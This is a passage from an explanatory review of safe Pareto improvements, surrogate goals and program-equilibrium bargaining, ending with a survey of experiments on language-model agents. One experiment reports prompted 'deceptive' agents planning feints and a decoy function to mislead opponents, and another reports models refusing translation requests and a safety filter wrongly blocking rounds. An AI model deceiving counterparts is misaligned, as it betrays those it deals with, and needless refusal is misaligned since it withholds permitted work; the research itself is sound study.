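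In general, players cannot be guaranteed a higher payoff, even if they renegotiate repeatedly and both must gain in every round. Player 1 might believe that player 2 will concede a little more each time and finally accept 1.01, leaving 2.99 for player 1. Player 1's best program then never offers player 2 more than 1.01. If player 2 believes the same about player 1, both end up with about 1.01, although a coin toss between Slots 1 and 2 would have given each an expected 2. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, in any bargaining problem with a continuous range of outcomes, such beliefs can keep both players arbitrarily close to the minimum for any number of rounds.

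A player who gets the minimum does no worse than if they had given in completely. This is valuable when a clash would be far worse than surrender, as when one side would set off a doomsday device. It is no help in the ten-dollar game, where a player who surrenders completely gets zero, the same as in a clash. In the war over a prize, each side expects more from fighting than from giving up the whole prize, so the theorem again guarantees no improvement. The players might still agree on one, but only by solving the selection problem.

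### Will others exploit a willingness to renegotiate?

Both results assume that nobody punishes renegotiation. When two programs don't end up renegotiating, each must treat the other exactly as it would have treated the other's default. This assumption can easily fail, as in the Scheduling Game, where one program yields only to the exact text "always Slot 1". If player 1 places "always Slot 1" inside a renegotiation program, the text no longer matches, so the other program chooses Slot 2 and player 1 gets nothing instead of 3. To satisfy the assumption, the yielding program would have to detect the default inside player 1's program.

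The Center on Long-Term Risk, which employs the three researchers who proved the theorem, defends the assumption by arguing that renegotiators can offer a fallback only to players who don't bargain harder against them. A player that made higher demands because of the fallback would then lose it. But the Center also describes an objection that it still plans to study. The argument supposes that players base their demands on detailed information about each other. A player may avoid using this information for fear of exploitation, and check only whether its opponent renegotiates. If that player doesn't renegotiate itself, it might make higher demands of everyone who does.

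Offering a fallback on this condition also requires each side to verify what the other would have done in different circumstances. A player who reads the other's complete program can check this by running its default. The player couldn't tell from a demand for 60% alone whether the other side would have demanded 50% without the prospect of renegotiation. The Center hopes that surrogate goals might avoid this difficulty. If an agent hands all its bargaining to a successor with a surrogate goal, others may need to verify only the change of goal.

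Finally, the theorem assumes that the players commit simultaneously. In a commitment race, a player may announce its program early to influence the other's choice. The Center reports that, in unpublished work, the main argument seemed to hold without this assumption, but the Center has not yet checked this precisely.

### Why a soft landing may raise demands

Even if nobody punishes renegotiators, the prospect of a mild outcome can change the defaults themselves. In the Scheduling Game, insisting on Slot 1 originally earned player 1 an expected 3w, so it yielded if w was below ⅓. If a clash leads to Slot 3 instead, insisting earns

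3w + (1 − w) = 1 + 2w,

which is more than 1 for any w above zero. Player 1 now insists however unlikely player 2 is to yield.

Suppose w is 0.2 and player 2 has in fact submitted "always Slot 2". Without renegotiation, player 1 would have yielded and player 2 would have got 3. With it, player 1 insists, the defaults clash, and player 2 gets 1. Renegotiation is still safe for the defaults the players submitted, because those defaults would have left both players with nothing if they hadn't renegotiated. But player 1 submitted a different default because renegotiation was possible, and the definition of a safe Pareto improvement doesn't cover that change.

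The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes two conditions that a player's demands might have to meet before others would take part:

- Participation independence: the player demands what it would have demanded if the other side had not taken part.
- Foreknowledge independence: the player demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part.

Player 1 meets the first condition in this example, because its program insists on Slot 1 whether or not player 2's program renegotiates. It violates the second, because it would have yielded had it known there would be no soft landing. The renegotiation programs of DiGiovanni and colleagues always meet the first condition, since the players submit them independently and each program's default acts as it would have anyway.

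The Center is not sure that the second condition is necessary, and describes both definitions as provisional. The second condition has a practical advantage if the other side turns out not to renegotiate. A player who was counting on renegotiation to soften a clash then gets a real one, while a player who meets the condition is no more likely to clash than before.

It also matters whether an agent adopts a surrogate goal before or after settling its demands. An agent that settles its demands first does so knowing that executed threats won't hurt it, whereas if it adopts the surrogate goal first, whoever sets the demands cares about the new target and has a reason to be careful. An AI developer could also rule out the approach by accident. The Center gives the example of a rule that an AI system may never change its values without human approval, which would prevent it from adopting a surrogate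 goal if a war had left no humans to ask.

The Center also acknowledges a flaw in the program that announces sets, and credits Lukas Finnveden with noticing it. The extended program offers the fallback to every opponent that uses a program of the same general form, however stubborn that opponent is. In the Scheduling Game, player 2 could accept only Slot 2 and the fallback. If player 1 refuses Slot 2, player 2 still gets 1, so it has little to lose by holding out. The theorem assumes players don't react this way, so its proof still holds, but the flaw makes that assumption harder to believe. The Center thinks making the offer conditional could fix the program, but hasn't yet confirmed this formally.

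### Commitments that others can check afterwards

Oesterheld and Conitzer's parliaments need to know that the other side's commission treats a harmless clash as a war. This is hard to verify, especially if the people deciding have something at stake. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, therefore study commitments where others can check whether the players kept them just by watching what they do.

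Their main device is a token game, in which the players write their choices on pieces of paper and reveal them together. The choices have no direct effect, but the players have committed to carry out a particular action or lottery in the real game for each combination of choices.

In one example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can claim all of it or only the disputed part, and can send its navy or make an announcement. Claiming everything is a dominated action, so both claim only the disputed part. The payoffs are:

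| | Real game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| **Both announce** | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| **Only the first sends its navy** | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| **Only the second sends its navy** | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| **Both send navies** | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each payoff v in the real game becomes 0.6v + 2 in the token game. The countries can produce these payoffs because some of the dominated actions lead to good outcomes. If both claim the whole seaway and only one sends its navy, that country gets 8 and the other gets −1. A lottery that gives the first country the 8 with probability ⅔ yields average payoffs of 5 for the first country and 2 for the second. Sauerberg and Oesterheld report −5.5 for the case where both send navies, but their formula gives −4, which the countries can reach on average by tossing a coin to decide whether they go to war or both make announcements.

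The token game doesn't encourage higher demands, because its payoffs keep the same proportions. In both games, a country does better to choose the navy if it thinks the other will do so with probability below 3/13. Nobody has to pretend that an outcome is worse than it is. But the countries must fight a real war whenever the coin toss requires it, and something such as a court or their reputations has to make them do so.

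Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an efficient algorithm can decide whether a game has a safe Pareto improvement when the tokens can stand for lotteries. If players can only promise not to use certain actions, the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast for every game. Oesterheld and Conitzer had found the same for changes to delegates' preferences. Players have the most scope when they can credibly reveal what they would have done. They can then always find a safe improvement if any inefficient outcome remains after they remove dominated actions.

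In all these arguments, we infer something about one game from assumptions about others. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) treats this reasoning as a general problem of inference. Each game is a variable whose value is its unknown outcome, and each assumption is a constraint on the outcomes of two games. One game is a safe improvement on another if its outcome is better in every combination of outcomes that satisfies the constraints.

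In the example, the first game is Chicken with an extra, dominated action. The second game removes that action, and the third replaces each payoff x in the second with 2x + 4. One constraint links each outcome of the first game to the same outcome of the second, and another links each outcome of the second to the corresponding outcome of the third. Combining the constraints shows that both players do better in the third game than in the first, without having to predict who swerves.

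With arbitrary constraints, deciding whether an improvement follows is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check, but no known method quickly settles every case. Simple rules, such as chaining two constraints or combining two constraints on the same pair of games, can miss valid conclusions. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that these rules find every valid conclusion in polynomial time if the constraints are "max-closed", meaning that each game's outcomes can be ranked so that whenever a constraint allows two pairs of outcomes, it also allows the pair made up of the higher-ranked outcome from each game. The assumptions about dominated actions and isomorphic games meet this condition. This makes the reasoning easier to automate, but its conclusions still depend on whether the assumptions are true.

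### How often safe improvements exist

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) tested several kinds of commitment on randomly generated two-player games. They created 50,000 games of each size from three to nine actions per player, with every payoff drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For each game, they recorded whether a safe improvement existed and how much the best one raised the players' total payoff.

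Token games did substantially better when players could promise to pay each other or to destroy some of their own payoff. Payments helped the most. Destroying payoffs helps because the token game must keep payoffs in their original proportions, and sometimes the available outcomes give one player too much to fit them. In a game with no ordinary token improvement, though, destroying payoffs can benefit only one player.

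The share of games with a safe improvement also depends on what players assume about each other. The main tests removed actions that another single action always beats. When Sauerberg and Oesterheld also removed actions that some mixed strategy always beats, the share rose by a relative 11.3% to 53.4%, depending on the kind of commitment.

A larger set of possible improvements can make the selection problem worse. Payments tended to make it harder to agree on an improvement, because they can also shift gains from one player to the other. Changes to delegates' preferences tended to cause disputes that were easier to resolve.

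Random games may also give too hopeful a picture of bargaining. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that if two or more different efficient pairs of payoffs survive the removal of dominated actions, a two-player game has no token improvement, even if players can destroy payoffs. All eleven efficient splits survive in the ten-dollar game, so it has no such improvement. Allowing payments doesn't help, because every efficient split already uses the full ten dollars and each player's share varies between splits. Any change that kept the proportions and left nobody worse off would therefore leave every payoff unchanged.

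An outside investor can get around this. The players commit to collect the ten dollars whatever they demand, and to give the investor whatever their demands would have wasted. After a clash, the investor gets all ten dollars and the players get nothing, just as before. If the investor thinks they will clash one time in ten, this promise is worth at least a dollar, so the players can sell it in advance for a dollar and keep 50 cents each. A clash still costs them as much as before, so they have no new reason to demand more.

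Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that this works in almost any game where the total payoff can vary. The players must not make any other commitments before the sale, since they could raise the price by making a clash more likely. They also must not learn the price before they play, because they could infer from it how likely the investor thinks a clash is. The investor profits when the players fail to agree, so it must not be able to influence their demands.

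## Experiments with language-model agents

Most of the programs described so far are short, and people worked out their behaviour on paper. Programs that try to analyse unfamiliar opponents have done less well in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's source code. The top three finishers ignored that code and played at random.

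Language models can read an unfamiliar program and estimate what it will do, but the estimate, unlike a proof, can be wrong.

### Predicting what a program will do

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested 12 models on 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. For each program, the model had to answer yes or no: would it cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates? Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran the programs to find the right answers. They also tested versions with the programs' class names hidden, and versions with every name scrambled, so that a label such as "TitForTat" couldn't give the answer away. These are the results for five of the models when they reasoned before answering:

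| Model | Original code | Class names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

Mistral Small got 79.7% right on the original code when it reasoned step by step, but only 40.2%, worse than a coin toss, when it answered immediately.

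The best model was wrong about roughly one program in eight, whereas DupocBot never cooperates because of a false proof. The question is also easier than the one a player faces in a program game. The right answer is "yes" both for a program that always cooperates and for one that would punish a defector, so a model can score well even if it can't tell them apart.

The models did worse on the 85 programs that randomise, but this may be partly due to the test itself. A program that cooperates with probability 0.95 in each round cooperates in all ten rounds in only 60% of matches, so a model can't tell from the code whether it will defect in a particular match. The programs also come from a public library, and the models may have seen some of them in training. Scrambling the names makes the programs harder to recognise but leaves their structure intact.

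### Programs that models write for themselves

In a second experiment, Kimi K2 wrote the programs for both players. The programs played ten-round matches, during which each received the opponent's current source code. After each match, both players could read the opponent's program and write a new one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner repeated this ten-match experiment ten times.

One base game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The other was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for collecting any coin, but collecting one of the opponent's colour also takes 2 points from the opponent.

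Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the players one of three aims:

- Payoff-maximising players were to get the highest score they could.
- Cooperative players were to do the same as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent, but could defend themselves against exploitation.
- Deceptive players were to maximise their score and consider misleading the opponent wherever that helped.

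Because the aims came from the prompts, the experiment doesn't show whether models would start deceiving each other without such instructions.

GPT-4o then classified the programs. Cooperative players mostly wrote defences against the opponent's previous program, and sometimes copied parts of it. Deceptive players tried to exploit the opponent most often and were the only ones to use feints regularly. Payoff-maximising players mixed attack and defence. Deceptive players did not score much more than their opponents, and cooperative players lost only moderately to the other two types. GPT-4o saw each player's private plan as well as its code, so its count of feints doesn't show how many an opponent could have detected from the code alone.

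In one run of the Coin Game, a deceptive player worked out that its opponent followed a fixed greedy rule. It planned to predict the opponent's next move and hide the prediction behind a decoy function that looked like an ordinary greedy rule. The finished program predicts the move but has no decoy. It also uses a built-in version of the opponent's old rule instead of reading the current code, so its predictions could fail if the opponent submitted new code.

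Other programs also relied much less on the opponent's current code after the first match. Yet GPT-4o judged only 9.9% of later programs to be unrelated to the opponent's previous program. The models did most of the code reading between matches, while their programs responded mainly to the history of moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and often turned into variants of tit for tat.

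Players using tit for tat can sustain cooperation without reading each other's code, so these results don't show that access to source code caused the cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report no comparison with players whose code was hidden.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated how the three types would spread through a population if types that earned more than average became more common. In the Coin Game, the payoff-maximising type took over from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative players was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. The researchers describe these outcomes as approximate program equilibria. That description is generous, because a program equilibrium requires that no other program would do better, and the simulation compares only three types.

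CliqueBot is brittle because it defects against any program whose text differs from its own. In a smaller experiment on this problem, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar opponents even when their text differed. In ten matches of 20 rounds, independently written programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

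However, the prompt suggested cooperating at first and using a strategy such as tit for tat when the code analysis was inconclusive, so two programs that followed this advice could cooperate without detecting any similarity. Each program also faced only opponents written under the same instructions, so the experiment didn't test whether a defector could fake similarity.

### Writing a best response to known code

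In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use a language model as an approximate interpreter of the other player's code. Their method keeps one player's program fixed while o4-mini reads it and writes a program in response. The method then runs both programs and reports any errors and the payoffs to the model, which revises its program. After several revisions, the players switch roles.

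The tests used three small games in which both players always receive the same payoff. In the Climbing Game, for example, the best pair of actions gives each player 11, but one mismatched pair gives each player −30. The programs reached the best outcome immediately in two of the games and after one update in the third.

A harder task required two players on a grid to pick up each food item together. Some episodes came close to the best score that Lin and colleagues observed, about 0.554. But the average was unstable and fell in the later steps, and at some steps the code didn't run. The method keeps the best pair of programs it finds, which here came from step 16.

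Lin and colleagues report no baseline, so their results can't show that reading the other program improved performance. In the three small games, a model could simply look for the largest number in the payoff table. Since the players' interests coincide, neither has any reason to break an agreement or hold out for a better one.

The finished programs also don't receive the opponent's code when they run, so they can't respond to changes in it. The method therefore produces a best response to a fixed program, and a player who used it in the ten-dollar game would give in to a fixed demand for nine dollars.

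### Strategies in plain language

Glass replaces programs with short written documents and uses a language model to interpret them. The base game is a version of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money and the other has no say. The dictator can share 60 units equally or take them all. Each player values an amount v at ln(1 + v), so sharing lowers the dictator's payoff from 4.11 to 3.43 and raises the recipient's from 0 to 3.43. A strategy therefore gains overall by sharing with five others if this leads one more to share with it.

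Glass entered nine strategies. Each acted once as dictator towards every strategy, including itself, for a total of 81 decisions. For each decision, Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies' documents and decided what the dictator's strategy required.

| Strategy | When it shares | Times it shared | Times others or its copy shared with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | The recipient would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.06 |
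| Cooperation coalition | The recipient is cooperative but not overly generous | 3 | 7 | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | The recipient would share with an unconditional cooperator | 5 | 7 | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | The recipient believes in reciprocity | 7 | 7 | 56.30 |
| Anti-exploiter | The recipient seems kind or cooperative | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | Copies of the recipient would share with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
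| Intelligence | The recipient's choices depend on the other player in a complex way | 7 | 6 | 52.86 |
| Generous | Always | 9 | 5 | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Never | 0 | 1 | 40.43 |

The dictators shared in 55 of the 81 decisions. Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it. Generous also did badly, since several strategies took from it. For six of the nine strategies, another strategy in the pool did at least as well against every opponent and better against some. The exceptions were Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Chivalry.

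Glass ran no version with hidden strategies, so the tournament doesn't measure how much visibility increases giving. In theory, visibility matters a great deal, because a dictator whose strategy is hidden always earns more by taking. The ranking also depends on which nine strategies were in the tournament.

GPT-5.6 Sol reached the same decision as Claude Opus 4.6 in 79 of the 81 cases, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 78. The disagreements were all over borderline questions, such as whether a particular strategy counts as too generous. Claude Fable 5's safety filters also blocked eight rounds involving Chivalry because they wrongly flagged its text as a cybersecurity risk, so an older model decided those rounds.

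Models can agree on an answer that the documents don't determine. When Mirror meets its own copy, the rule "share if the other would share" is consistent with both of them sharing and with both of them taking. FairBot avoids this ambiguity through Löb's theorem, and ε-grounded FairBot avoids it by sometimes cooperating without checking. Mirror has no such rule, so the model has to choose. In one round that Glass reproduces in full, Claude compared Mirror to tit for tat and concluded that copies of Mirror would share with each other.

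Glass argues that whoever wrote such a strategy would want this, but he attributes the choice to the adjudicator, not the strategy. Two players who each used their own model to interpret the documents might resolve the ambiguity differently.

The result most relevant to conflict involves Cooperation coalition and Chivalry, two strategies that both reward cooperation. Cooperation coalition takes from a third strategy, Generous, because Generous also rewards defectors. Chivalry protects Generous, so it takes from Cooperation coalition, which takes from Chivalry in turn. Over their two rounds together, Cooperation coalition and Chivalry each get 4.11 instead of the 6.87 they would have got by sharing.

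Glass also simulated populations in which strategies that earned more became more common. Under strong selection, about 80% of 2,000 random starting mixtures ended with Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator surviving and Generous almost extinct. In the rest, Generous survived and Cooperation coalition almost disappeared. Total payoffs in the two outcomes differed by only 0.3%. Generous and Cooperation coalition therefore lose far more by punishing each other than is at stake in their disagreement.

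### Making a substitute threat as effective as a real one

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can adopt a surrogate goal, an added goal meant to draw threats away from what its owner cares about. In one of its 101 scenarios, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy an advertisement. It threatens either to spend money on spreading rumours about the restaurant or to burn the same amount of its own money. Burning the money doesn't harm the owner, but a model with the surrogate goal should give in to both threats equally often. Each scenario also includes a pointless threat that the model shouldn't give in to.

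They compared four methods:

- A plain prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trains the model on examples, so that it responds to substitute threats as it would to real ones.
- A three-step scaffold uses separate prompts to detect a substitute threat, translate it into the corresponding real threat, and respond to the translation.
- A variant of the scaffold uses a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

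The last prompt in the scaffold doesn't mention surrogate goals. If the first two steps work correctly, the prompt contains an ordinary threat, and nothing in it should make the model respond differently than usual.

Oesterheld and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each threat and measured the squared difference between the probability of giving in to the substitute threat and the original model's probability of giving in to the real one. Fine-tuning did best, the three-step scaffold did almost as well, and the plain prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning and the scaffold also left responses to real threats almost unchanged.

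A test for side effects used 1,216 scenarios in which the model could prevent money from burning but nobody had made a threat. A model that had come to care about burning money in general might act differently here. The three-step scaffold changed the probability of intervening by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9 points, the plain prompt with reasoning by a little over 5, and the plain prompt without reasoning by more than 10.

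The plain prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some unrelated tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, while GPT-4 was unaffected. Fine-tuning and the scaffold had little or no effect on these tests, so the scaffold did better overall.

Even small errors could matter if a threatener can predict the model. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a mean squared error of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points. In the earlier factory example, B would do better to threaten the factory if the delegate's probability of paying to save the flag fell from 0.70 to below about 0.692. In the experiment, both threats cost the threatener the same, so the threatener would do better to make the real threat if the model were even slightly less likely to give in to the surrogate one.

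The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the fine-tuning was done in April 2024, two years before the paper appeared. Newer models may follow a plain prompt more reliably, so the poor results from plain prompting may not apply to them. The argument for separating the scaffold's prompts depends less on the model.

The ranking of the two best methods is also uncertain. Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which refused so many translation requests that the basic scaffold produced usable results in just 55 of the 101 scenarios.

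The researchers also had to adjust the models' ordinary behaviour for the test to work. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made equal treatment trivial, and others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The final prompts therefore encouraged more varied responses and told the models to ignore pointless threats. The results show that a model can treat two threats alike, but they don't show that it responds sensibly to either.

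The threats in these scenarios don't come from a second player, so the experiment doesn't test whether a threatener would believe the agent has the surrogate goal, switch to the harmless threat, or demand more because of it.

### How the set-ups compare with the theory

Program equilibrium assumes that programs read each other exactly, that their outputs are binding and that they eventually halt. The four studies meet these assumptions to different degrees:

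| Study | Reading | Binding | Halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | Programs receive the exact current code, but the models see only the previous version | For one match, after which the model can rewrite the program | Matches have a fixed length, and later programs rely mostly on past moves |
| Lin and colleagues | The model reads the exact code, but the finished program doesn't | While the other player's program is being revised | Programs don't simulate each other, though some fail to run |
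| Glass | The adjudicator reads both documents in full and interprets them | The adjudicator's decision is final | The adjudicator gives an answer even when two are consistent |
| Oesterheld and colleagues | Neither side reads the other's procedure | The model's answer counts as its decision | The researchers sample again after a refusal or invalid answer |

The experimenters' software enforces every decision, so none of the studies tests whether players would keep an agreement they could break. Complete access to the text is also a weaker condition than it is in the theory, because a language model can misread texts that a program would compare without error.

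None of the four studies tests bargaining between two models when either could start a costly fight. The players in Lin and colleagues' games want the same outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, both players can end up worse off than if they had cooperated, but they have no surplus to negotiate over and no threats to carry out.

Glass's two enforcers come closer, because they lose payoffs by punishing each other over a difference in norms. But the dictator always earns more by taking than by sharing, so it gains directly from each punishment, whereas a player that starts a war or carries out a threat usually loses something by doing so. Carrying out the threats in Oesterheld and colleagues' scenarios would hurt the threatener, but the model only decides whether to give in, and nobody decides whether to carry out the threat.

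The ten-dollar game would be a simple next test. Models could write programs for it with and without access to each other's code, and researchers could count how often the demands clash.
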